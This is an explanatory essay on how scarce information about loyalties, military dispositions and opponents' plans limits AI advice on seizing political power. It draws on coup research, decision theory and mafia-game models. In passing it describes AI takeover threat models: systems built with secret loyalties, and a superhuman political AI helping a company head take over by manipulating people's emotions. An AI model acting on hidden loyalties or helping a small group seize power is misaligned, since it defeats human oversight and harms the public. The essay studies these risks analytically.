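# How information limits AI advice on seizing and holding political power

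## What does an adviser need to know to give good advice in a struggle for power?

People who hold political power or want to take it rely on advisers to tell them who supports them, who might move against them and what to do next. AI systems can now do some of this work by reading laws and news reports, comparing a situation with past cases and drafting plans. Researchers have begun to ask whether such advice could help a small group seize a country, or help a ruler escape the limits on their office. The answer depends partly on how well the system reasons and partly on what it knows. Much of what matters in a struggle for power is known only to a few dozen people, who have good reason to keep it secret.

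In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties. And a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, cyber offence, persuasion and strategic planning. They think the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup.

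The three researchers discuss political advice as part of their argument about exclusive access, under the name "enhanced political strategy". They claim that a leader with sole use of a huge, skilled AI workforce could win elections by strong majorities, target disinformation, form valuable alliances, dismantle checks and balances while keeping plausible deniability, and exploit legal loopholes. An appendix adds advice on which deals to make and which positions to adopt. Their case rests partly on how much thinking the AI could do. A developer could run millions of copies, and each might do a month's or a year's worth of thinking in a day.

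The claim concerns AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and the Forethought researchers say they do not know how large an advantage such AI would have over humans in politics. Imagining an enormous number of expert engineers working very fast gives some idea of what superhuman ability would produce in weapons research. Politics seems to benefit less from additional people, so imagining many fast political experts is a poor guide to what superhuman ability would achieve there.

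Davidson was more doubtful still in an August 2025 interview, Filan's podcast episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He found it "a lot less clear" whether a head of state could stage a coup through exclusive access alone, without loyal AI systems spread through the army and the government. The most obvious use of a brilliant adviser would be to ask it how to get those systems installed. A leader who already had them would have little need for a strategist, and would need to know much less about what soldiers think, since the machines would obey. Until then, the leader depends on people, and the adviser needs some idea of what those people will do.

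### Coups, self-coups and the people who attempt them

Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016) quotes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's definition of a coup attempt as an explicit action, involving some part of the military, police or security forces, that aims to overthrow the government. Singh counts an attempt as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and a substantively different one takes over. By his count, most countries had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000, including 80% of those in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% of those in Latin America.

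The definition excludes revolutions, civil wars, mutinies over pay and conspiracies. Excluding conspiracies makes sense for counting, but it means the data omit plots that their members abandon or that the police break up early. This omission matters because the planning stage is when an adviser would have the most to do and the least information.

A self-coup is an unlawful seizure of further power by a leader who already holds office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term for a power grab by people already in political power, and Davidson calls this an executive coup. A self-coup often has no single date, because the head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law step by step until no check remains. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most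 observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

The incumbent is the person or group that holds power and controls the state's security services and records. A plotter is anyone secretly preparing to take power unlawfully, from inside or outside the government. A president preparing a self-coup is both, and so must keep the plan secret but can also consult the state's files. Davidson told Filan that rulers of countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, start from the strongest position because they have completed half or more of the steps.

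### Skill and inputs

Advice depends on the adviser's skill, meaning how well it reasons, and on its inputs, meaning the facts, reports and data it reasons from. Two advisers with the same file can give different advice because one reasons better. But even a skilled adviser cannot recover information left out of the file unless it can be inferred from the rest.

After a failure, it is often hard to tell whether the adviser lacked information or used it badly. Suppose an adviser puts the chance that a general will stay loyal at 80%, and the general defects. The adviser may have lacked a crucial report or misread the reports it had. Its estimate may also have been right, since outcomes with an 80% chance fail to happen about one time in five.

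The political advantages Forethought lists require very different information. To find a loophole in an emergency-powers law, an adviser needs the text of the law and the courts' past rulings, which most countries publish. Election campaigns depend on polls and voting records, and a campaign can commission or buy a good deal of that. Alliances are harder, because the adviser has to know what a possible ally wants and would settle for. To help remove a check on power, the adviser has to guess how particular judges and officers will react. In one of the Forethought report's own illustrations, a head of state with superhuman political advice also uses AI to watch the population, which gives the imagined adviser a supply of new information in addition to its skill.

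What is scarce, then, is information about people. It comes in three kinds: elites' loyalties, the dispositions of the security forces, and opponents' plans.

Elites are the people whose support a ruler cannot easily do without, such as ministers, generals, party bosses and senior judges. Their loyalty means whom they would back if they had to choose. In Panama in 1988, one of Manuel Noriega's deputy commanders fell out with him and attempted a rebellion. A month earlier, an adviser to Noriega would have wanted to know about that man's loyalty more than almost anything else. Normally only the official, and perhaps a spouse or close friend, knows whom the official would back, and a loyalty that has lasted twenty years can end in an afternoon. Hardly anyone writes it down. Personnel files and security reports record what people did and what they said in front of others, and a frightened official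 says what the ruler wants to hear. The Panamanian commander did want to sign a confession of past crimes, and Anderson, a human rights lawyer, went to the house to take it down with a notary standing by. By then it was no use as a warning, and Noriega's forces surrounded the house that night.

A disposition is what a unit or an official would do if ordered to act for or against a seizure of power. If a president orders the battalion nearest the capital to clear a square full of protesters, the defence ministry's records will list the battalion's strength, barracks and commander, but not whether the soldiers would obey. The colonel may have a view, but he cannot be sure of the captains, and they cannot be sure of one another. Singh analyses coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose, so a disposition is partly a guess about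 other people's guesses. Dispositions go out of date faster than an adviser's other inputs. A rumour that the next regiment has changed sides can reverse one within the hour, so an assessment from last month may describe a battalion that would now do the opposite.

An adviser needs to know what opponents plan to do, and when. For example, the leaders of a parliament may have agreed to vote on Thursday on removing the president, and chosen which court to turn to if troops block the doors. Only a small group knows such a plan, and they guard it. But people who act together have to agree on times and tasks, so plans leave behind drafts, messages and orders far more often than loyalties do. Even an exact copy of a plan can mislead, because the group may change the plan when they suspect a leak or see their rivals move. A plan may hold for weeks in quiet times but less than a day in a crisis.

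Situational awareness means having a good current grasp of all this: who is where, what they want and what they are about to do. AI-safety researchers also use the phrase for an AI model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested, but here it has only the older meaning. Forethought's *Design sketches*, a set of proposals for AI tools, uses "strategic awareness" for something close to that older meaning, a more accurate view of one's own situation. Forethought expects that if many people had such tools, it would be harder to exploit gaps in what others know. If only one leader had them, that leader could presumably exploit those gaps more easily.

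### Why inputs may now matter more than skill

As of December 2026, AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had stood open for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their skill at political strategy is less certain. Davidson expected in 2025 that strategic planning would come later than coding and mathematics, because a computer can automatically check a proof or a program during training but can't do the same for a plan that plays out in a complicated society. There is little direct evidence. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, gave strategy scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had the models react to one another's moves. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could slide into spirals of move and countermove. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, since it comes from a small number of scenarios and a few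 models, but it does suggest that AI systems still have weaknesses as strategists. Their reasoning has improved very quickly, however, while the supply of facts about what a particular colonel will do has not grown at a comparable pace. If both trends continue, more and more of an AI adviser's mistakes will come from the information it has been given rather than from its reasoning.

### Two positions

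One position holds that every set of inputs has an information ceiling, the best result that any adviser, however capable, could reach from it. Anderson quotes an older version of this idea from Edward Luttwak's 1979 book on coups. Luttwak called coups "quite unpredictable" and asked how anyone could account scientifically for the ambitions of a few strategically placed individuals. Anderson's own, milder view is that game theory has to start from an understanding of the particular society, which journalists and even novelists often supply better than abstract models do. An AI system may well have read all the journalists and novelists, but it will not have read about the ambitions of an officer who has told nobody about them.

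The other position holds that a capable enough system can infer or collect the information it lacks. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, imagines a company head who rises to power with the help of Agent-5, a superintelligent system that is superhuman at politics. In a comment on the scenario, Kastner tentatively suggests that a system only as good at politics as the best humans might have "a big shot" at the same result, provided that it was extremely well informed about what every human actor wants and knows, and could influence all of them in a coordinated way. Kastner pictures the system spread across the internet, learning which emotional triggers work on each person. The company head also starts with power and prestige, which Kastner considers important to the story.

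That argument depends heavily on the adviser being well informed. Kastner and Luttwak could agree that facts about individuals decide these struggles, but they disagree about whether a machine could obtain those facts. It might infer them, for instance by working out a minister's likely loyalty from recorded speeches, promotions and past quarrels. It might also collect them by searching records or questioning people. Inference fails if the evidence is missing or supports several explanations equally well, and collection fails if the people who know lie or refuse to talk.

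The two positions also imply different benefits from a better model. If inputs cap the advice, each upgrade to the model should help less than the last when the information stays the same, and one additional reliable report could improve the advice more than an upgrade would. If a capable system can fill the gaps in its information, a better model should also obtain better information to work from.

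## How much can better analysis add when facts are missing?

Luttwak and Kastner disagree partly about politics and partly about arithmetic. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can help with the arithmetic. It provides a way to calculate what a piece of information is worth, and therefore the most any adviser could gain from it.

### What a report is worth

Suppose a president is considering a move that will work only if a key commander supports it. Acting is worth +1 if the commander supports the move and −3 if he does not, because failure would hurt the president more than success would help. Doing nothing is worth 0. The adviser knows only the commander's general record and puts the chance of support at 60%.

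On that basis, acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the best choice is to do nothing. Acting makes sense only if the chance of support is above 75%, the point at which expected gains and losses are equal.

Now suppose an informant reports whether the commander will support the move, and is right 80% of the time. In 100 such situations, the commander would support the move in 60 and oppose it in 40. The informant would say yes in 48 of the 60 and, wrongly, in 8 of the 40. After a yes, the chance of support is therefore 48 in 56, or about 86%, and acting is worthwhile. After a no, it is only 12 in 44, or about 27%. Advice to act only after a yes yields 0.48 × 1 − 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 on average. The best available average without the informant was 0, so the report is worth 0.24. Certainty would be worth 0.6, because the president would act in all 60 of the good cases and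 none of the bad ones.

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the information is available beforehand. Write w for the true state of the world, a for the action, u(a, w) for the payoff and S for the report. Then

V(S) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, w) | S] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, w)]

The first term is the average payoff from choosing the best action after reading each possible report. The second is the payoff from the best action chosen without a report. Information that cannot change the decision has no value, even if it is accurate. For example, if the informant were right only 65% of the time, a yes would raise the chance of support to about 74%, still below the 75% needed to act. The president would therefore do nothing, whatever the informant said.

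The 80% report is a single yes or no, so even a brilliant adviser has only four ways to respond to it.

| Rule | Average payoff | Shortfall from the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Act only after a yes | 0.24 | 0 |
| Never act | 0 | 0.24 |
| Always act | −0.60 | 0.84 |
| Act only after a no | −0.84 | 1.08 |

An adviser could choose between these rules at random, but that gives an average of their payoffs, which can't exceed the highest one. So 0.24 is the information ceiling for this report, however long the adviser thinks about it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the term "rational agent benchmark" for this maximum.

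A poor reader can do much worse than the ceiling. Someone who distrusts all informants gains none of the 0.24, and someone who hears every answer as a yes ends up at −0.6. Even a reader who reverses the report's meaning only one time in ten gets 0.132, a little over half of what was available. If the error rate is above about 22%, the reader would do better to ignore the informant. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about people who consult AI systems. The value of a signal is the most they can gain from it, and they get less if they misinterpret it or give it the wrong weight.

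Perfect reading and a second informant help about equally here. Teaching the careless reader to read perfectly adds 0.108. Giving a perfect reader a second, independent informant of the same quality adds 0.096, since the president would then act only if both said yes. But once the reader is perfect, reading can't improve further, so the remaining 0.36 between the single report and certainty has to come from better information.

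A planted source who always says yes is worse than no source if the adviser trusts it like the honest informant, because the president then always acts and loses 0.6 on average. An adviser who knew the source was planted would ignore it and lose nothing. Suppose there is a chance q that the informant is planted. Acting on a yes then yields 0.24 − 0.84q on average, which is negative once q exceeds about 29%. The harm comes from misjudging the source's reliability, and whether AI can detect such sources in practice is a separate question.

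### Why processing cannot improve on the source

The calculation so far concerns one decision. In 1951 the American mathematician David Blackwell proved a theorem for comparing sources of information across all decisions. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, lists it among Blackwell's three most consequential results. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the value of information back at least to this work.

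Blackwell's comparison depends on the idea of garbling. One source is a garbled version of another if someone could produce it by taking the original reports and altering them at random, without looking at the world again. The careless reader above does exactly this. Taking an 80% report the wrong way round one time in ten has the same effect as receiving a report that is right 74% of the time. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the half of the theorem that matters most here: garbling can never raise expected utility in any decision problem. In symbols, if S′ is a garbling of S, then

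V(S′) ≤ V(S) for every payoff function u

The theorem also holds in reverse. If one source is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, the second must be a garbling of the first.

Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, because the better source for an adviser depends on which mistake would be worse. A timid informant might say yes for only half of the commanders who are supporters, but never for an opponent. An enthusiastic informant might say yes for every supporter and also for half of the opponents. With payoffs of +1 and −3, the timid informant is worth 0.3 and the enthusiastic one nothing. With payoffs of +3 and −1, the timid informant is worth nothing and the enthusiastic one 0.2.

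The data-processing inequality is a related result from information theory. Suppose the adviser writes a memo using only the informant's report. The memo can then depend on the commander's real intentions only through the report, so it can't contain more information about them than the report did. The usual measure is mutual information, written I, which is how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a chain from the world W to a report S to a memo M,

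I(W; M) ≤ I(W; S)

In the example, the adviser starts with about 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the commander, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The 80% report supplies about 0.27 bits, and no memo based on it alone can supply more. Bits do not measure a report's value, however, since the 65% report supplies about 0.06 bits but is worth nothing for this decision.

For an AI adviser, S has to cover all the information available to the system, including what it learned in training. A model trained on a thousand histories of civil-military relations has information about how commanders tend to behave, so the inequality applies to the histories and the report together.

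### Longer thinking without new facts

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) applied the inequality to AI models that reason at length before answering. They gave 14 models factual questions from three benchmarks, with no access to outside sources, and varied how long each model could think. For most models, longer thinking didn't consistently improve accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini hardly changed when it used more than eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model produces).

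Some of the models became more confident anyway. On one benchmark, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers at higher effort were to questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. In one case it started with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and became fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. A political adviser with the same habit would be dangerous, since a ruler might take a longer, more confident memo as a sign of better evidence.

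The same experiments also show when more thinking helps. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than 10%. They call the first case compute-limited, because the model can reach the relevant information but hasn't yet extracted it, and the second information-limited. Newer models know and reason much more than these models from 2025, but the inequality holds for a model of any ability.

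Their paper also turns the ceiling into a minimum error rate. If the true answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates, and the system has I bits of information about it, then

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

Suppose an adviser has to name the one officer among 1,024 who leaked a document. Identifying the leaker with certainty takes 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,024). If all the available evidence provides only four bits, the adviser will be wrong at least half the time.

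The proof covers any fixed store of information, but the low ceiling the researchers found depends on the kind of question. They model the answers as arbitrary facts, like a stranger's birthday, which nobody could work out from general patterns. A commander's loyalty is less arbitrary, because officers whose relatives the president has jailed are presumably less loyal on average than officers whose relatives he has promoted. An adviser can therefore use general knowledge to make an initial estimate.

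The inequality and the theory behind it assume an observer with unlimited computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the standard theory misleading for real systems, for which computation can create usable information. They point to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started with only the rules and no human games to learn from. The rules already determined which moves were good, so in the classical sense AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though training brought it to superhuman strength.

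Better analysis can add more to some kinds of political advice than to others. A constitution and the rulings on it are rather like the rules of a game, and enough computation may reveal a loophole that no lawyer has noticed. But no amount of computation can establish a commander's undisclosed intention, because the available records don't determine it.

### A hidden minority against an uninformed majority

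The commander is only one unknown person, but a government that fears a plot faces a harder version of the problem, in which any of thousands of people may be an enemy and the enemies know one another. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) analyses a party game with this structure. A town has R residents, and M of them secretly belong to the mafia. The mafia members know one another, while each citizen knows only their own role. Every day the whole town votes to eliminate one resident, whose role then becomes public. Every night the mafia eliminates a citizen. The citizens win if they eliminate the whole mafia while at least one citizen is still alive.

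The three mathematicians proved that, in their model, the citizens' best strategy is a lottery. Every resident announces a number at the same moment, and the sum determines whom the town eliminates. No strategy does better, including watching who votes for whom and who sounds nervous, because the mafia members can follow any strategy the citizens adopt until they form a majority. Their behaviour then contains no evidence about their role, so even a perfect reasoner could not use it to identify them.

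Under these rules, the two sides have comparable chances of winning when the mafia has only on the order of √R members, where R is the town's population. In simulations, the chances were even at about 0.643 × √R members. That is 64 people in a town of 10,000, or 643 in a city of a million, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the city.

Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, objected that the theorem as stated did not guarantee this conclusion. The objection seems to rest on a misreading, since Yao's counterexample uses bounds that change with R, while the original theorem requires fixed bounds. Yao then derived the square-root result another way. He also proved a conjecture from the original paper about how often each side acts. If the majority acts in two-thirds of the rounds instead of half, the hidden group must be on the order of R to the power of two-thirds. The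 mafia's strength therefore comes partly from knowing more and partly from acting every night as well as every day.

Adding a detective, who learns one resident's true role each night, gives the citizens more information without changing the voting. Braverman and colleagues showed that with even one detective, the contest stays close as the population grows only if the mafia remains a fixed share of it. In a city of a million, where 643 mafia members were an even match for the citizens without a detective, the bounds in the proof imply that the citizens now win more than 70% of the time. With enough detectives, the citizens can probably defeat any mafia that makes up less than half of the town.

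The detective helps the town more by confirming who is a citizen than by finding mafia members. The mafia will probably kill the detective before most of its members are found, leaving the citizens to face the rest without help. In the winning strategy, the detective instead collects the names of confirmed citizens, secretly sends them the list and asks to be eliminated. The elimination reveals that the detective was genuine, so the people on the list know they can trust one another. They can then coordinate their votes, much as the mafia coordinates its killings.

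The model is an imperfect guide to politics. Its detective is never wrong, and the strategy needs secure private messages and anonymous votes, which a frightened government may not have. But real plotters are much worse at imitating loyal people than the mafia in the model. They meet, hesitate and make mistakes, so reasoning about their behaviour can help. The theorem describes the extreme case where behaviour reveals nothing, and in that case a modest number of true facts is more useful than any amount of intelligence.

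### Could a far superior mind do more with less?

The best argument against putting much weight on the ceiling is that humans may be nowhere near it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes this argument through a story in *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars flicker in a pattern for about six weeks, delivering one bit per second and some four million bits in all. Humanity spends years working out that the message shows objects in a universe with different physics from ours. More messages arrive at ten-year intervals, and the later ones look much as people predicted. Eventually humans understand the slow-witted senders well enough to trick them and escape into their world. The senders never suspect anything, having believed that there is a limit to how much one can learn from sensory data.

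In the story, the senders stand for us and the humans stand for a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky claims that such an AI, watching an apple fall through a webcam, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, and a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he argues that when people hear that something has a bound, they assume the bound is close to what they are used to.

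The argument is stronger than it may look when applied to the commander. The president needs less than one bit of information about him, and a career leaves thousands of bits on record. Suppose an adviser has 25 clues, each only 60% reliable and each independent of the others once the commander's true position is fixed. Any single clue is worth nothing, because even a favourable one leaves the chance of support below the 75% needed to justify acting. A human adviser might look at only a few. But the advice is worth about 0.35 if the adviser weighs all 25 and recommends acting when at least 14 point to support. That is more than the 80% informant was worth, and all of the gain comes from analysis.

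Still, 0.35 is the most that even a better mind could get from these clues, and it is well short of the 0.6 that certainty would bring. The figure also depends on the clues being independent. If all 25 go back to one rumour in the officers' mess, together they are worth only as much as that rumour, which is nothing. A skilled analyst may notice the common origin and avoid being misled, but would still have one clue instead of 25.

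A computational physicist who writes as titotal made a similar reply about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The first few video frames rule out an enormous number of possible worlds, but after 2,000 frames, one more adds almost nothing. The gravitational attraction between two apples on a table is so weak that the slightest breeze hides it. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction with a 160 kg ball and a specially built balance, shielded from the wind. No amount of thought about ordinary footage could have replaced that equipment. The post's opening pictures of an apple and some grass turn out to be computer graphics, made by programs with no general relativity in them.

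Some of titotal's readers were unconvinced. One argued that general relativity might seem as simple as Newton's theory to a superintelligence, which would then keep both in mind until something distinguished them. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, who claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration. But keeping both possibilities in mind helps an adviser less than it helps a physicist. A commander has two obvious options, and any competent adviser is already considering both. The adviser has to judge how likely each one is, which takes evidence that distinguishes them.

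So Yudkowsky's argument and the information ceiling are compatible. Greater intelligence brings an adviser closer to the ceiling and leaves the ceiling where it was, unless the adviser also uses its intelligence to collect new data. What the story does show is that nobody should estimate the ceiling from what human analysts have managed so far. (Forecasting has a separate limit in chaos, which, as Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain, makes tiny uncertainties grow until even an unlimited intellect cannot predict the outcome.)

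### Data and judgement

If AI makes analysis easier to produce, economists would expect the things that analysis depends on to become more valuable, much as a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) applies this reasoning to war. Avi Goldfarb is an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay studies technology and security at Georgia Tech. They treat machine learning as a way to make predictions with little effort, and argue that it makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Both are often scarce in war, so they expect greater reliance on AI to make the people involved more important.

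Their earlier essay *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) defines prediction as filling in missing information from the data available, and judgement as deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In the commander example, the informant's report is data, the 86% is a prediction, and the payoffs of +1 and −3 are judgements. Changing the judgement changes what the data are worth. If the president rated failure at −1 instead of −3, the best choice without a report would be to act, and the 80% report would be worth 0.20 instead of 0.24.

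Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgement is. Machines have the advantage in logistics, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, while people have it in strategy and command, where data are sparse and goals are hard to define. A struggle for power seems to belong with strategy and command. It also involves intelligent opponents, who Goldfarb and Lindsay expect will try to corrupt the data or change the problem once a machine gets good at solving it.

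The claim about data has held up better than the claim about people. It follows from the mathematics above and applies to both human and AI advisers. If a file contains almost nothing about the commander, a general learns no more from it than an AI system does. The general may know more about him from years of serving together, but that advantage comes from having more information.

Judgement has proved harder to keep separate from prediction. According to a commentary published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the line between machines that predict and humans who judge will become increasingly blurred. Goldfarb now accepts part of this view, agreeing in *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, an interview with the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, that a machine with enough data can learn to predict human judgement too. But he added that there may never be enough data on some judgements,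 and that what people want can change. He also admitted that he had not foreseen how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay wrote that AI can use statistics to fill in missing data, but that judgement is as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age. He also put the chance of an AI system exceeding humans in every area at very nearly zero. Progress since then has made that forecast much harder to defend, but his argument about data doesn't depend on it.

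The podcast's hosts tested the distinction with the example of a system trained on past data that sees a crowd carrying umbrellas and concludes that it is raining, when the crowd is actually part of the umbrella protests in Hong Kong. Goldfarb called this a failure of prediction, and said that judgement means deciding whether avoiding such errors is worth the trouble. One host, Andrey Fradkin, objected that a modern reasoning model would check the weather forecast. The other, Seth Benzell, asked what would happen if a government takeover meant the official weather data could no longer be trusted. Goldfarb thought this was unrealistic for the weather, but it is an ordinary problem for an adviser in the middle of a coup, because the sources it would use to check a doubtful report may have just come under new control.

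## Why are loyalties hard to read even for a perfect analyst?

The calculations above treated the commander's support as a fixed fact that a good enough informant could report. Real loyalties are often harder to read. The commander may praise the president in public and despise him in private. He may plan to follow whichever side looks likely to win, so that his loyalty depends on what he expects other commanders to do. Or he may not have made up his mind. Better sources can uncover a hidden opinion, but they are less useful when his loyalty depends on what he expects others to do, and no source can report a decision before he makes it.

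### Hidden opinions

In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study called Iran an island of stability and considered the Shah very secure. The Soviet Union, which had the KGB to inform it, kept supporting him until his last few weeks in power. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. In December 1978, a month before the Shah left Iran, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take their leader when his French visa ran out.

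The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains such surprises by preference falsification, which means publicly showing support one does not privately feel, usually out of fear. In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of professing a view they don't hold. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's, and let S be the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have. The person publicly backs the opposition when

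F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

People get social rewards for siding with the opposition or the government, and each side's rewards grow with its expected support. They also get satisfaction from being honest, which grows as their public position gets closer to their private one. Somebody who hates the government will speak out while the opposition is still fairly small, and a lukewarm critic will wait until it looks strong. A minor event that slightly raises the opposition's expected support can therefore bring out a few people, whose appearance raises it again and brings out more.

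Kuran was explaining mass revolutions and excluded coups that only replace one group of leaders with another. But his reasoning probably applies to coups too, because a general has at least as much to lose from an honest remark as a shopkeeper does.

Loyal and disloyal officers may applaud equally hard, and a regime can force reluctant generals to stand on parade. Edmond (2007), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change*, points out that everyone may know the regime has this power without being able to see when it is used. More footage of parades then adds little to what an analyst knows, and surveillance records of what frightened people say have the same weakness. Still, the general knows what he thinks, so a better source could reveal this and raise the information ceiling.

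### Loyalty that depends on other people

Suppose a president orders ten battalion commanders to close parliament, and all ten would rather refuse. Refusing alone is dangerous, so most of them will refuse only after others have. The first will refuse whatever happens. The second needs to see one refusal, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. If everyone can see what the others do, the first commander's refusal leads the second to refuse, then the third, until all ten have refused.

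Now suppose the second commander hears a false rumour that the first has given in. He expects to be alone if he refuses, so he obeys. The third sees one refusal instead of the two he needs, so he obeys too, as do the other seven. Nine of the ten battalions march on parliament, even though the commanders' private opinions and the number of refusals each one needs have not changed. An adviser who knew all those opinions and numbers still could not predict the outcome without knowing what the second commander believed about the first that night.

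If the last eight commanders each needed only one refusal, the first commander's refusal would lead all eight to refuse, and the second would soon see his mistake. An adviser who knew how many others each officer needed to see refuse could still tell a fragile army from a steady one, even without knowing which way the fragile one would go.

Singh's *Seizing Power* bases its account of coups on this kind of dependence. The evidence is a set of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. The case studies cover seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and one in the Soviet Union.

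Singh's account competes with two older views. The first treats a coup as a battle, won by the side with better tactics, speed and secrecy. The historian Danny Orbach associates this view with Luttwak in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). Singh replies that both sides want to rule the country rather than wreck it, so they hold back from using force, and a side that starts to lose usually surrenders or flees. The second view treats a coup as a violent election in which officers back the side they agree with. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said that their politics had little to do with their choice, and that self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers had pushed them towards the likely winner.

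An adviser could know every officer's true political opinions and still predict badly. A reviewer of Singh's book for the political science site Good Authority made a similar mistake with the general public, calling another coup in Lesotho unlikely because surveys showed that most citizens rejected military rule. The reviewer later admitted that this was "totally wrong" as a way of predicting support for a coup.

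The statistical evidence for Singh's theory is weaker than the interview evidence. In a review of *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) notes that it relies on two correlations: coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them and when earlier coups in the same country succeeded. Singh reasons that a general can more easily convince the army that the outcome is settled, but a general also commands more firepower, which would explain the first correlation just as well if coups were decided like battles.

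Singh also puts great weight on broadcasting, because a convincing announcement that the coup has already won may persuade officers to join and so make itself true. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster TRT, CNN Türk and the newspaper Hürriyet, and the coup still failed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, raises this against the theory. President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone, angry crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup. (A tip-off had also upset the plotters' timing.)

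The failed 2016 coup in Turkey shows that holding the broadcast studios isn't enough when people have phones. It does less to undermine the idea that a coup is a coordination game, since Erdoğan's appearance presumably changed what officers expected of one another. But hardly anyone measures officers' expectations before a coup, so defenders of that idea can explain almost any outcome afterwards by supposing that expectations changed in time.

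Orbach objects that shared beliefs can matter more than messages. In July 1944, German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler kept assuring colleagues that the whole army was with them. The claim stopped being credible once it was clear that Hitler had survived the bomb, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow their generals against him while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some generals sympathised with a rebellion by junior officers until the emperor ordered the army to crush it. In both cases, ideology limited what officers could plausibly expect of one another. That makes an analyst's job easier, because a belief shared by a whole army is much easier to discover than one colonel's guess about another.

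### Before anyone has decided

Two commanders might each rather be on the same side than fight each other. Each will then obey the president if he expects the other to obey, and refuse if he expects the other to refuse. Both outcomes are stable, so even an analyst who knew exactly what the two men want could not predict from that alone which one will occur.

Edmond models the same situation for a whole population. A regime of strength θ falls if the share of people who rise against it exceeds θ. A regime with θ below 0 falls whatever people do, and one with θ of 1 or more always survives. Between those values the regime is fragile. If everybody expects an uprising, it is worth joining and the regime falls, but if nobody expects one, nobody joins and the regime stands. Both outcomes are possible even when everyone knows θ exactly.

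In global games, a branch of game theory, each person has slightly different private information about θ, the regime's strength. Under certain conditions, this leaves only one possible outcome. In Edmond's simplest version, the regime falls if θ is below 1 − p, where p is what a person gives up by taking part, relative to the prize. If p is 0.4, any regime weaker than 0.6 falls. A perfect analyst who knew θ and p could then predict the result.

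Real politics may be less orderly than this. The prediction depends on people having little information in common, and clear enough public news can bring back several possible outcomes. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) also reports that laboratory experiments have given the theory only limited support. Finally, the models assume that people know their own minds, but a captain who has never been ordered to fire on a crowd may not know what he would do.

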